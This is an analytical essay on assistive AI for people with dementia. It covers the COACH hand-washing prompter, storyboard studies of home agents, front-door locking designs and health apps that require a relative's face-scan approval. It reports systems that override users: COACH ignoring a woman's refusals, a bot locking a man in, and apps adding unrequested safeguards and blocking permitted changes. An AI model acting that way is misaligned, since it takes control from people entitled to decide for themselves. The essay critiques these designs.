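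Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that the pauses before COACH's prompts may have helped. Participants sometimes carried on correctly after several seconds, longer than most caregivers would wait. A caregiver who stood outside the door for a while might have achieved some of the same improvement, but the trial didn't test this. With six participants in one care home, it can't settle the question, and there is little other evidence. The systematic review *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities* found only three studies of hand-washing by people with dementia.

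### What agency amounts to here

The participants didn't choose COACH or its settings. Other people consented on their behalf, a caregiver asked them to wash, and a researcher they couldn't see switched COACH on. Some may not have known that a machine was speaking to them. By most of the tests that applied to phone permissions, the participants had very little say.

Yet the 92-year-old, who had needed her caregiver's help about twice in every wash, now washed her hands without it. She turned the taps herself and took as long as she liked, and the voice usually stayed silent while she was managing. Hoey and colleagues note that depending on a caregiver can make people feel angry and helpless, particularly in the bathroom. Doing the task without a caregiver gives someone back control over part of her day. COACH can support this agency even if she never learns that the system exists.

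However, the trial measured steps and interactions, not whether anyone felt more independent. It counted a step as fully independent even when the person completed it after a COACH prompt. That is fair if the prompt reminds them of something they were trying to do, as a shopping list would, but less fair if they are simply obeying it.

The 89-year-old's agency also depended on whether she could refuse. When COACH told her to use soap, she often replied, "No thank you, I don't want to". COACH had no speech recognition, so her answer had no effect. In its model, inaction could only mean a lack of awareness or responsiveness, with no category for someone who knew what the soap was for and didn't want it. COACH therefore responded to her refusal with more detailed prompts and then called a caregiver. The score sheet also gave a refusal zero, the same as no attempt. She did use the soap when a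 person asked, but this doesn't show what she wanted. She may have needed a human cue or found it harder to say no to a person.

### Whose goal is clean hands?

One could object that COACH gives people more control over a task that someone else chose for them. The designers set the model's reward for a finished wash at 300 points, and that reward is the same whether or not the person wants clean hands.

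An older woman with dementia has probably washed her hands every day for eighty years. If she walks to the sink, turns on the tap and then loses her place, she has stopped because her memory failed, not because she changed her mind. A reminder helps her finish what she started. The same technology would impose a new aim if it prompted her to take up daily exercise because her family thinks she should.

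This reply is convincing when she starts the task herself, but in the trial a caregiver brought her to the sink. A habit also includes when and how someone does a thing. If a woman has always rinsed her hands without soap before lunch, COACH would not support her habit, because it would keep prompting her to use soap. A care home may have good reasons to insist on soap, such as preventing infection, but then it should defend the rule with those reasons instead of saying that the goal is hers.

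Mihailidis and colleagues suggest introducing COACH early in dementia, so it can learn how each person prefers to wash. This would also let people say whether they want it at all. They would still need a way to refuse on a particular day. A system that recognised "no" could stop prompting, or send someone to find out what the person meant.

### Language models and caregivers who check

Later work has tried to fit prompts to the person better. *Affect Control Processes* (2013) proposed matching the emotional tone of COACH's prompts to how each person sees herself, and tested the idea in simulation. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) has a language model write what a robot will say. The model's instructions specify whether the person is forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, and how much help to give, from encouragement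 ("Keep at it") through hints ("Is there anything missing?") to direct instructions. COACH could not represent all of this. But the robot states the task even at the level called "no assistance", so it stays silent less than COACH did.

*An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) uses a language model to simulate people with dementia doing everyday tasks. Simulations could help designers catch bad prompts before real people hear them, but they can't show whether someone with dementia would feel helped or bossed about.

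Mihailidis's group has also turned to reminders on phones and other devices, where nobody can see whether the task gets done. A person may tap to acknowledge "Brush your teeth" and then forget to do it. *Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI* (Lai, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for people with early-stage dementia in which the language model GPT-4 writes a follow-up question for each reminder. The caregiver approves or rewrites the question, the person answers it, and GPT-4 rates the answer as a low, medium or high concern for the caregiver. Two people who had cared for relatives with dementia helped design the system. They recommended questions that someone can answer by looking, such as "Is your toothbrush wet from brushing?", because "Did you brush your teeth?" relies on memory.

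The researchers tested the system on 64 real reminders, and GPT-4 also wrote the answers. When the system had background information about the people involved, it gave 189 of 192 answers the rating the researchers considered correct. No one with dementia used the system, and the test excluded medication reminders. Lai and colleagues ask whether it would reduce caregivers' stress or only replace one job with another, since caregivers would have to review questions and train the system.

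With COACH, a caregiver came when someone was stuck at a sink, while this system could report on much more of a person's day, with reminders for brunch, a television programme and quiet time on the balcony. In one test without background information, GPT-4 rated the answer "I wasn't hungry" to a question about brunch as a low concern. The researchers counted this as a mistake because a caregiver might want to know about a missed meal. Reporting it is sensible if the person has been losing weight, but it also makes the person's decision to skip brunch something for a relative to follow up.

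## Home agents for people with memory problems: in the background or in the conversation

An AI agent in the home could track an older person's spending, driving and use of the front door for years, and report what it found to a relative. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) asked older people in the United States how much of this they would accept, and whether memory problems changed their answer.

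### Two stories about a bot

The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, used a method called speed dating, in which people discuss a series of short illustrated stories about technology that doesn't exist yet. This lets designers learn people's limits before building anything. After each story, a researcher asked a question about the need behind it, such as whether an agent should decide when someone is no longer safe to drive.

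Sixteen of the participants were older adults who considered themselves healthy. The others were nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and the relative who mainly cared for them. Most participants had low incomes. Sessions lasted about an hour. The healthy participants saw an average of six storyboards, and the pairs saw three or four. In early tests, people with memory problems were wary of "AI" and "agents" but more open to the same stories about a "bot", so the researchers used "bot" instead.

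In one storyboard, Pat, who has memory problems, is driving to a doctor's appointment with her son. The week before, she stopped at a green light while he was in the car. He suggests that he drive from now on, and she replies that it happened only once. The bot then says that she also veered onto the shoulder and almost missed a stop sign that week.

In another scenario, Veronica goes out for groceries and leaves her husband Felix at home. Felix has memory problems and has wandered off a few times, though someone found him each time. As he walks towards the front door, the bot locks it. He can't open it, and the bot messages Veronica that he tried to leave.

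### What each group wanted

The healthy participants mostly wanted what Chang and colleagues call an unremarkable agent, which works in the background and needs little thought. It would catch mistakes, handle routine jobs and otherwise follow instructions. A 64-year-old woman thought of it as a backup. An 80-year-old woman liked the idea that an agent would simply report what had happened, whereas a son might be "trying to take away your freedom".

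Most participants with memory problems wanted a "remarkable" agent, one that is visible and takes part in family discussions. A 69-year-old man imagined the bot attending a family meeting. A 70-year-old woman wanted to name the bot in her legal papers while she still had her "mental faculties", so it could help carry out her wishes for her last days. Chang and colleagues conclude that these participants wanted an advocate to speak for them when they no longer could.

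Caregivers wanted the final say because they felt responsible for what happened. A 20-year-old man who looked after his mother was happy to talk things over with the bot, but said, "I would like to make my own choice." But a 65-year-old husband thought a sufficiently intelligent bot should share in decisions. Caregivers also worried about getting too many alerts. One woman said messages about her husband's driving would only stress her, but she also didn't want him to hurt anyone.

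The contrast between the healthy participants and those with memory problems is less reliable than it looks because the two groups saw different stories. Healthy people in the early tests couldn't relate to characters with memory problems, so the researchers made every character in the healthy group's version healthy. A healthy participant who wanted the bot to stay in the background was thinking about a person who could manage alone, and might have answered differently about Felix.

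The researchers also grouped people by how they saw themselves. In a questionnaire, seven of the 16 "healthy" participants reported memory problems, as did five of the nine caregivers. Only one person in the study had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. The results may therefore show how people's wishes change once they accept that their memory is failing, which can happen long after it starts to fail.

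Each pair also took part together, and it is hard to say you don't want your daughter to control the bot when she is sitting beside you. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) found the same difficulty among relatives, who held back sensitive information when the patient was in the room.

### The fear of being told on

A 71-year-old woman with memory problems worried that the bot could "rat you out" if her children asked it how she had been driving. People usually say this about an informer, which fits the earlier evidence that people apply social rules to talking machines. She still thought it would be wise to get a bot before her memory declined. Caregivers had secrets too, and one feared that the bot would repeat something incriminating to the police.

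Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found that older people already manage such secrets carefully. They interviewed ten older adults who reported cognitive decline, each with a caregiver, three times over about three weeks. One 86-year-old woman, who used a power wheelchair and needed help getting dressed, left her front door unlocked for a neighbour who came in every morning. She hid this from her son, who had a full-time job and three children. She wanted to stay independent of him. An agent that warned him about the unlocked door would be reporting a real danger, but it could also expose an arrangement that let her keep living at home.

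Secrecy also had drawbacks. Many of the older adults skipped meals, put off bathing or cancelled medical appointments, and their caregivers didn't mention any of it to the researchers. Lee and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, an agent that could be an "early noticer" of such changes. It might at first give a neighbour only the details needed for one task, and later send a short summary to family further away.

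### From tool to coach to advocate

Chang and colleagues propose that an agent's role should change as its user's memory changes. It would start as a tool for reminders, transport and bills. Later it would become a coach, which might check on the user's memory and talk with her about what lies ahead, and finally an advocate that represents her wishes to other people. For her caregiver, the agent would change from a tool into an adviser.

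An agent that speaks for someone needs to know that person's habits and preferences, which take time to learn. The agent would have to start learning them before the person's memory declined, when people in the study least wanted it. Chang and colleagues call this the paradox of adoption. Many healthy participants even feared that accepting such help would make dementia more likely. Yet they expected that if they ever needed an agent, it would already know them well.

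Chang and colleagues attribute much of this reluctance to denial, which seems right in some cases. One woman said her 92-year-old mother-in-law had knocked about four side mirrors off her car and stopped driving only when a mechanic refused to inspect it. The woman was fairly sure that she herself would know when to stop. But the 74-year-old who wanted no help with her bank account because she checked it almost every day may have been right, and so may the woman who disliked smart homes because somebody could break into the system.

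They suggest getting round the paradox by introducing the agent decades earlier, perhaps when a couple's children start school and the family calendar gets complicated. It could learn in the background until someone needed more help from it. The agent would then have the knowledge it needed but not the permission, because a woman who accepts a calendar assistant at 40 hasn't agreed that it may speak for her at 80. Someone would have to ask her about that separately, while she could still refuse. Some of what the agent had learned would also be out of date by the time she needed that help.

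### Whose agent it would be

In a companion study, *Dynamic Agent Affiliation*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked 38 people who such an agent should work for. Participants expected it to work for the older person at first and to shift gradually towards her caregivers as she declined. Those who already had memory problems wanted it to make decisions the way their caregivers would, and they increasingly worried about being a burden. People without children were more willing to hand control to the agent.

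An agent that reasons like the caregiver can't easily be the person's advocate. Suppose Pat wants to stay in her own home and her son wants her to move into care. If her agent has come to reason as he does, nobody is arguing her side. Giving caregivers the control they want creates the same problem, because a son who controls the agent's settings can silence it whenever it disagrees with him.

One participant had a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend said nothing because she was afraid of losing her son's love. The participant thought an agent could raise the matter for her, since the son couldn't accuse it of wanting something for itself. This is the study's strongest example in favor of an agent that advocates for its user, although it came from someone in the healthy group. The idea would work only if the son couldn't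 switch the agent off and didn't suspect that his mother or her friend had told it what to say.

Even an agent that only reports facts can favor one person over another. The bot in Pat's car accurately mentions two lapses, but none of the journeys she completed safely, while she is arguing with her son. If it had told her privately after each lapse, she could have raised the subject herself or decided to stop driving. She might also have ignored it and hit someone, so privacy can't be the only consideration.

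Separate agents are one alternative. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025), which concerns families with teenagers, proposes agents that keep separate memories and share information with consent. The family agrees in advance which dangers an agent must disclose. Pat's agent might not report one missed stop sign but would report a second. Another agent could advise her son without access to her records. But teenagers usually gain independence over time, and Pat's family would have to revise the thresholds as she lost hers.

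### Speaking for someone without steering her

Chang and colleagues suggest that an agent could use a record of someone's past decisions to work out what that person would probably have chosen. This prediction has the same weakness as a phone's prediction of its owner's answers, and here the person may be unable to correct it. Suppose Pat's family is considering a day centre, and the agent, which has ten years of evidence that she dislikes group activities, tells them she wouldn't want to go. That may have been true for most of her life, but she may now be lonely and willing to try it. Her family could easily give her hesitant yes less weight than a confident statement from a machine they consider objective.

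An agent would steer the discussion less if it reported what she had said and when, and left the conclusion to others. It could also ask her the question again, with her family present and plenty of time to answer. Even then, its choice of which old remark to repeat and how to word the question would influence the discussion.

The agents the participants described may not need to be advocates. The 69-year-old man wanted his family to settle its views at a first meeting and then give the bot "a more coherent and unified set of instructions" at a second, with some back-and-forth discussion. The 70-year-old woman imagined the bot "providing the data" to her lawyer, financial adviser and doctors, who would make the decisions. Both wanted a visible agent that took part in the conversation, but it isn't clear that either wanted it to argue with the family.

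### How it would know when to change

Software may become good at detecting decline. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, a voice agent interviewed older adults with cognitive impairment and people who knew them well, and its assessments showed promising agreement with specialists' assessments. But a diagnosis doesn't determine which decisions a person can still make. Pat may be unable to drive safely but still able to choose her doctor, and her abilities may be better in the morning than in the evening. If her agent switched from tool to advocate for all decisions at once, it would switch too early for some and too late for others.

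If the agent changes role too early, it takes authority from someone who can still use it and may give her family a false idea of her condition. If it waits too long, bills go unpaid, and she may no longer be able to say what she wants an advocate to defend. Asking her won't always help. Lee and colleagues describe a man of 64 who proudly showed them the alarms and calendar he used to run the household, while his wife mouthed "no" to the researcher. She had been quietly doing what he forgot so that he could keep his role in running the household. An agent that corrected him would be accurate, but it would undo her effort to protect that role.

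An agent would be safer if it proposed one change at a time, such as paying the electricity bill, and told her what it had noticed. She could then object, and the family could reverse the change if it proved unnecessary. The family meeting that the 69-year-old man imagined would be a good time for this, if the person with memory problems attends both parts.

### Four designs for Felix's front door

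The researchers used the door storyboard to test how far an agent may go in restricting what a user does. Samantha Reig, one of them, describes her project as a study of whether an agent may, for instance, disable a car or stove or keep exits shut. Chang and colleagues don't report how participants reacted to the locked door, but other studies help compare it with three alternatives.

| Design | When Felix reaches the door | Cost to Felix | Cost to others |
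|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | It won't open, and Veronica gets a message | He is confined and doesn't know why | Veronica may come home to a frightened or angry husband |
| Alert | It opens, and Veronica gets a message | He may get lost or hurt, and she knows whenever he goes out | Veronica is always on call |
| Ask | A voice asks where he is going and says when Veronica will be back | He has to explain himself at his own front door | Veronica must step in if his answer settles nothing |
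| Accompany | Somebody goes with him | He is seldom alone | Somebody gives up time, or the couple pays |

The automation scale assumes one user, but the lock involves two. The bot works at level 7 for Veronica, because it acts and then informs her, and at level 10 for Felix, because it acts without telling him and gives him no way to object.

Families lock doors because wandering can be fatal. According to the Alzheimer's Association's *Wandering*, six in ten people with dementia will wander at least once. *The use of global positional satellite location in dementia* reports that about 40 percent get lost outside the home, and just under 10 percent do so repeatedly. It adds that those who get lost are often near home, in familiar places and at fairly low risk. The Alzheimer's Association suggests fitting bolts out of sight but tells families never to lock a person in at home. The bot locks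 Felix in, and if a fire started while Veronica was out, nobody would be there to open the door.

Locks can also make life at home worse. Brijnath, Rao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 family carers and 25 health professionals in Bengaluru for *Relational Solidarity and Conflicting Ethics in Dementia Care in Urban India*. After a relative went missing for hours, families often put several locks on the front gate. Carers said their relatives then became more aggressive and complained of being imprisoned.

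An alert lets Felix leave, but Veronica then has to judge from the supermarket whether he is collecting the newspaper or heading for the main road. In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Löbe and Petersen (2025) showed 12 people with dementia and 15 family caregivers in Germany a story about a GPS bracelet that could report where its wearer was, or only when he left a set area. Many hoped it would let people go out alone. Some caregivers thought they would have to be constantly alert. One man with dementia said that a person who kept going to a lake after being told not to would "certainly be reproached afterwards". An alert can therefore restrict someone even though he is free to leave, because he may stay in to avoid an argument.

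Experience with real trackers has been better than this suggests. *State-of-the-Art Sensors for Remote Care of People with Dementia during a Pandemic* describes a two-year study in which people with dementia valued the freedom and didn't feel watched, perhaps because their carers checked the location only when necessary. But some wearers don't know they are wearing a tracker. One man in Bengaluru used one to find his father, who left the house at six or seven in the morning. The man's sister had told their father it was made of gold so that he wouldn't give it away, and the family secretly took it off him at night to charge it. This deception let him keep taking his walks. Brijnath and colleagues also noticed that families were more willing to let men go out alone than women, so a woman in Felix's position might get the lock instead of the alert.

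Asking has the least evidence behind it. It could work if Felix is looking for Veronica and has forgotten that she went shopping, because the agent can tell him where she is, which removes his reason for leaving. It works less well if he says he is going home, which the Alzheimer's Association lists as a sign of wandering risk in people who are already at home. The agent then still has to choose between the other designs, as it does if he doesn't reply or if a voice frightens him because he can't see anyone speaking.

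Accompanying Felix lets him go out safely, but it takes another person's time. Chang and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will need 1.2 million more care workers between 2020 and 2030, and one caregiver, a 76-year-old woman, told them that she and her husband couldn't afford to hire help. An agent might help by finding someone who is going out anyway. Lee and colleagues call this piggybacking, and saw neighbours do it for shopping and trips to the bank. A neighbour who walks her dog at ten could take Felix along, but she would have to know why he needed company, and he would lose his time alone. A caregiver in the German study said that if she had dementia, she would prefer a tracker to having someone with her all the time.

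Locking Felix in while he is alone is the hardest of the four to defend. On a quiet street in daylight, the agent could ask him where he is going and alert Veronica if he leaves anyway, so the decision stays with him. The alert may come too late if the house is beside a fast road, so somebody should stay with him there. The couple could choose between these designs while Felix can still weigh them, though how much that choice counts later depends on mental capacity law.

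### Agents that people have lived with

Agents in real homes have so far been much simpler than the bot in the storyboards. Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, look back on trials in which 26 people with mild cognitive impairment and their care partners each had a Google Home speaker for ten weeks. The speaker spoke only when someone gave it a command or had set a reminder. Chang and colleagues' healthy participants asked for this kind of passive assistant, but it suited these users badly. They had complete control over when it spoke, but often couldn't benefit from it because it understood only fixed phrases that were hard to remember.

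Care partners set up most of the reminders and calendar entries, and tended to do this themselves instead of teaching the person with memory problems the commands. Some felt relieved once a reminder worked. But because they did the setup, they also largely decided what the smart speaker did for the other person.

Seven of the pairs also tried a version that spoke first, to remind them about medication. People questioned the reminders, with remarks such as "Are you sure I have not taken it", but the system couldn't explain them or use what people told it about their pillboxes. About 38 percent of the interactions came from misunderstandings like these. Language models should handle such conversations better, but an agent that speaks for someone would have to justify far more than a pill reminder.

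Zubatiy and colleagues are now testing Robin, an assistant based on a language model, with older adults who live independently in an assisted living community. Robin starts a conversation twice a day, at times the resident chooses, with news such as the weather and the day's activities. The agent speaks first but the user decides when, which is a compromise between working in the background and in the foreground. One resident asked whether she had to do anything or whether it would "just work". If she doesn't answer Robin, she may have heard all she needed or may have been in another room, and Robin's records don't show which.

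Trials with people who have dementia are even smaller. *Remindful* (2026) tested a reminder system in two homes, for four weeks in one and eight in the other. In the four-week home, three iPads delivered 144 reminders to a person whose granddaughter was the caregiver. A few weeks is long enough to show whether reminders arrive and make sense, but it would take years to observe an agent changing from tool to advocate.

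## Health apps that require a relative's approval

Some health apps already give relatives the final say that caregivers in the storyboard study wanted. One app showed a 60-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment a prompt asking whether to change the time of a reminder. When he tried to press the button himself, the app required his family to confirm the change and a second person's face to be scanned.

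Meng and colleagues heard about this while studying how 45 people with cognitive impairment used conversational health software. The impairment was mild in 22, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. The researchers interviewed 31 of them directly. Six doctors and eight relatives described the other 14, who included everyone with severe impairment. About half of the 45 had used assistants that answer medical questions, and 28 had used apps for managing their health. Fewer had used memory and reasoning exercises or companion chatbots.

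### Five kinds of safeguard

Meng and colleagues group what the software did into five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | Limits what it will say and how firmly | A man asked whether his dizziness was serious, and the reply was that it could be many things and he should contact a doctor |
| Human oversight embedding | Involves a relative or clinician before the user acts | The face scan |
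| Cognitive engagement maintenance | Asks questions that make the user remember or reason | A man couldn't find his medicine, and the app asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | Limits conversation and suggests other company or activities | A chatbot sometimes stopped and told a man to go and do something else |
| Risk transparency and control | Warns about recording, data use or danger, and offers settings | A warning told a woman to leave a problem to her family, and she stopped without fully understanding why |

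The questions about the drawer are meant to help the user think. The other four mechanisms protect users by limiting what the software does or what they can do with it on their own. Meng and colleagues count all five as accessibility features because they let people continue activities that might otherwise be too difficult or unsafe. The face scan fits this description badly, since the man believed he could make the change himself and the scan prevented him from doing so.

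An app can also involve relatives less forcefully. Another man's app prompted him to show its advice to his daughter, who read it and told him what to do. He could have chosen not to show her, but the man with the reminder had no such choice.

### The same safeguard for different people

The study's central finding is that a safeguard that helps someone with severe impairment can restrict someone with mild impairment. Almost all the participants with mild impairment described this conflict, as did many with moderate impairment. A 67-year-old man complained that his app told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. He did accept some caution from the app, as he was the man who had asked about his dizziness and trusted the app more after it refused to diagnose him.

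Questions meant to keep people involved could also drive them away. The man with the reminder said his app kept asking him things step by step when he was already tired, until he no longer wanted to use it. "This kind of care makes me suffocate," he said. A 66-year-old woman said the accessibility features were themselves barriers, because tasks she used to complete alone now took many steps and involved other people. *How is autonomy supported for people with dementia* reports that nursing home residents, too, sometimes got tired of staff asking about their preferences, however kindly the staff meant it.

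One man who saw a notice about recording didn't understand what recording meant and felt uneasy. Another understood enough to hold some things back, which could be harmful if he left out a symptom. Neither notice did much to support informed consent. A better one might tell the user who could listen to the recording and why, and let him continue without being recorded.

The best evidence that people's needs change comes from a 69-year-old man with moderate impairment. He said that limited information would once have made him "quite angry" but now suited him because he could feel himself slowing down. But he was talking about short answers, not about needing a relative's permission. The evidence that safeguards help people with severe impairment comes entirely from doctors and relatives. The study therefore has stronger evidence that safeguards restrict people with mild impairment than that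 they help people with severe impairment.

### When nobody complains

The accounts of people with severe impairment contained almost no complaints. A relative of a 67-year-old woman said, "She just does whatever she's told," and saw no sign that she found the safeguards troublesome. Her silence is little evidence that the safeguards suited her if she would have stayed silent either way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard is equally likely to suit a user or frustrate her. If a user with mild impairment stays silent 90 percent of the time when the safeguard suits her and 10 percent when it frustrates her, her silence raises the probability that it suits her from 50 to 90 percent. If a user with severe impairment stays silent 95 percent of the time when it suits her and 90 percent when it frustrates her, her silence raises that probability only to 51 percent.

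Meng and colleagues suggest that some people may no longer be able to recognise a restriction or put their objection into words. They consider it equally plausible that people have lowered their expectations or got used to the app, or that their caregivers are dealing with the difficult parts. One relative said of a 70-year-old man, "We basically click for him, and he just follows." People with severe impairment also used the software less often and for simpler things, so they had fewer occasions to be frustrated.

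These explanations call for different responses. If a woman is frustrated but can't say so, someone needs to find another way to notice her frustration. If her son does all the clicking, designers should ask how much work this is for him and whether she could make some of the choices herself. If she is content, designers can leave the app as it is.

People's objections may also go unrecorded. The COACH trial, for example, scored a refusal the same as no attempt. *I Choose to Live, for Life Itself* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider version of this problem in South Korean home care, based on interviews with 23 patients, health professionals and care workers and 60 hours of observation. Standard forms left out much of what staff knew about patients' lives, and patients' wishes got lost in informal messages. An app's records could likewise contain no objections because users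 had no way to enter them.

Researchers can look for signs other than complaints. Kelly, in *Recognising and supporting self in dementia*, observed and filmed 14 people with dementia in long-term care and recorded how their well-being changed during different interactions. Researchers could use the same method to check whether someone who never complains about an app becomes distressed when using it. Meng and colleagues propose measuring how often users start an interaction themselves and how often they challenge or change a suggestion. A caregiver's satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measures because it might increase when the user stops taking part.

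Asking people directly is still worthwhile. According to *I'm Not a Risk-Taker* (Behrens, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), people with dementia can express their values and preferences long after the disease has affected their ability to make decisions. A woman who can't compare privacy settings may still be able to say that she doesn't want her son to read her messages.

### Dignity, self-respect and personhood

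The man who said he should have his own dignity could have meant either the dignity that everyone has or self-respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* explains that dignity, in the sense most important to human rights, is a worth or status that all people share equally and don't have to earn. He has it whatever his diagnosis, and no app can take it away. Self-respect is his sense of his own worth, and the way others treat him can damage it. Writers on dementia often use "dignity of identity" for something close to self-respect. *Dementia and dignity of identity* (Cruise and Lashewicz, 2022) describes it as a status that other people can raise or violate.

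A person's dignity is a status that gives others a reason to respect it. The encyclopedia describes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's comparison with a man who is legally free but held in chains. The chains wrong him because he still has the status of a free man. Similarly, an app that needlessly sends a man's decisions to his family for approval fails to respect his dignity without removing it, and may also harm his self-respect.

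An app can therefore wrong someone who doesn't feel insulted. If the woman who does whatever she is told is capable of choosing when to get her reminders, it is disrespectful not to let her, even if she doesn't complain. A justified safeguard may also hurt someone's feelings without wronging them.

Tom Kitwood, a British social psychologist whose work has strongly influenced dementia care, was concerned with how such treatment affects people. His *On being a person* defines personhood as "a standing or status that is bestowed upon one human being, by others", which involves recognition, respect and trust. He argued that when a person with dementia seems to be disappearing, the disease may be only part of the cause. The people around her may also be undermining her, even if they are kind and mean well. He called this undermining "malignant social psychology".

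*Personal detractors* (Forester-Morgan and Mould, 2021) lists 17 forms of it that Kitwood identified. Disempowerment means not letting someone use abilities she still has, which is what the man with the reminder described. Imposition means overriding someone's wishes or denying her a choice. Infantilisation means treating her like a small child, and an adult who has to consult his family about everyday matters might well feel that an app is doing this. Withholding means refusing attention that someone asks for. A chatbot that ends a conversation seems to do that, but one doctor in Meng and colleagues' study wanted chatbots to push people away, for fear that chatbots would weaken fragile human relationships. Kitwood was writing about how people treat each other, so we can use his list to look for places where an app may do harm, but not as evidence that it does.

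In a commentary published with the chapter, Jan Dewing objects that Kitwood's definition makes personhood a gift from other people, when it should be a moral entitlement. If other people can bestow it, they can also withhold it, and someone whom everyone ignored would have no grounds to complain. Dewing's objection is convincing about a person's basic status. Kitwood's account works better as an explanation of how everyday treatment can wear down a person's self-respect and abilities.

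### The dignity of risk

Protecting people can be disrespectful, because respecting them includes letting them take reasonable risks. This claim is known as the dignity of risk. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, Perske (1972) argued that people with intellectual disabilities, for whom the title uses the period's term, should have a "fair and prudent share" of life's ordinary risks.

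Perske had seen this in practice in Denmark and Sweden. Members of youth clubs in Stockholm travelled to unfamiliar parts of the city and had to find their own way home. In one workshop, a 19-year-old man with Down's syndrome operated a press that could have crushed his hand. In another, deaf men with intellectual disabilities worked at heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so their foreman helped them manage the risk by teaching them to watch for the signs.

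Perske argued for allowing such risks mainly because people need them to develop, and because removing every risk lowers people in their own eyes and in the eyes of others. The first reason is weaker for someone with dementia, whose abilities are likely to decline even with practice, but the second applies just as well. However, Perske's evidence was a series of anecdotes, and he didn't report how often anyone got hurt.

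He also objected to special rules based on who people were instead of what they were doing. Some local governments required an outside fire escape and other expensive changes before a small group of people with intellectual disabilities could live in a two-storey house, while a family of the same size could move in without those changes. The face scan is a similar rule if the app requires it for every change because the user has a diagnosis.

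Many people would rather avoid risks. Behrens and colleagues interviewed seven nursing home residents with dementia, who described themselves as risk avoiders. *Towards capturing meaningful outcomes for people with dementia in psychosocial intervention research* reports a European consultation in which people with dementia wanted to feel safe but also stressed their right to take risks. These wishes are compatible, because a cautious woman can decide for herself to have her daughter check every change to her medicines.

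### The case for deciding alone

The argument against requiring a relative's approval from someone with mild impairment has three premises:

1. She can still make many everyday decisions, and her diagnosis alone doesn't show which ones she can't make.
2. If she can make a decision, she is entitled to make it, even if others think she is choosing badly, provided that the risk is reasonable and falls mainly on her.
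3. If the app requires a relative's approval, the result no longer depends on her choice alone, because the relative can refuse.

The app therefore shouldn't require her relative's approval for such a decision just because she has a diagnosis. *Autonomy and its relevance for the construction of personhood in dementia*, a 2024 review, supports the first premise by arguing that other people's prejudgments deprive people with dementia of autonomy they could still exercise. The second premise is the dignity of risk. The third holds even if her relative always says yes, because she still needs permission to get what she wants.

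Caregivers object that people could be harmed. One doctor worried that AI would say "random or inappropriate things" and that patients would believe them. This challenges the first premise, because someone may feel sure of a decision without understanding it. People can also misjudge how well they are coping, like the man whose wife quietly did what he forgot. But the doctor's worry is mainly about bad advice from the software, which is a stronger reason to limit what an app says about dizziness than to stop a man from moving a reminder.

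Interviews can't show how often these safeguards prevented harm. Meng and colleagues had no records of dangerous changes that relatives stopped or harmless ones that they delayed, and they didn't compare people whose apps required approval with similar people whose apps didn't. Even approval records would need careful interpretation, because relatives can get approval fatigue too. A daughter who has to scan her face at work whenever her father changes a reminder may soon approve changes without checking what they are.

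The other objection concerns accountability. A second doctor said that human involvement makes people feel more secure because at least doctors are accountable. Relatives often have to deal with the consequences of a bad decision. This challenges the second premise, since few risks affect only the person who takes them. In *Supporting activity engagement by family carers at home*, a woman called Lorna recalls that her husband would take the dog out for perhaps three hours, while she worried "like hell". She let him go because she didn't want to take away that bit of independence, but another wife might reasonably have refused to accept that worry.

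Accountability is a good reason to involve someone who can judge the decision. A doctor can tell whether a change to a prescription is safe, but a son may know no more about it than his mother does. His face scan proves he was there but doesn't show that he understood the change. The scan might also let the app's maker blame the family when something goes wrong. Both objections are strong when a mistake could be serious.

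### Approval that depends on the stakes

An app could therefore base its approval rules on what might go wrong. Let p be the probability that a change is a mistake a relative would catch, H the harm the mistake would do, and c the burden of requiring approval, including the delay and the user's loss of control. Requiring approval is worthwhile only when p × H is greater than c. The following example uses invented numbers, with c set to 1.

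| Change | Harm if it is a mistake (H) | Expected harm when mistakes are rare (p = 0.05) | Expected harm when mistakes are common (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a reminder to take a walk | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Move a reminder for a routine tablet by several hours | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Switch off reminders for a medicine that is dangerous to miss | 100 | 5 | 50 |

For both users, a relative's approval is justified for the dangerous medicine but not for the walk. The severity of the impairment changes the answer only for the routine tablet. An app that based its approval rules only on diagnosis would either require approval for someone's walks or fail to require it for someone else's dangerous medicine. Meng and colleagues don't report what the 60-year-old man's reminder was for, so it is impossible to say whether the face scan was excessive in his case.

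This calculation should count more than injury as harm. *Community-engaged intervention mapping for developing the DIGNITY program*, a 2026 paper on nursing homes, also lists emotional, social and financial harms, among them the loss of autonomy and confidence. Refusing a change can therefore also cause harm.

A defender of the dignity of risk could object that the calculation treats a person's right to decide as just another factor to weigh, which a large enough harm will always override. A stricter design would use the stakes only to decide when to check that she understands the change. If she does, the decision stays with her. This design is closer to the legal test of capacity but harder to build, because an app would have to distinguish a person who has misunderstood from one who understands and disagrees.

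For the walk, the app could make the change and offer an undo button. For the routine tablet, it could explain the likely effect in a sentence and let her confirm, with the option of calling someone she trusts. For the dangerous medicine, it could keep the reminder on until she spoke to a pharmacist or doctor, who could judge the risk better than a nearby relative.

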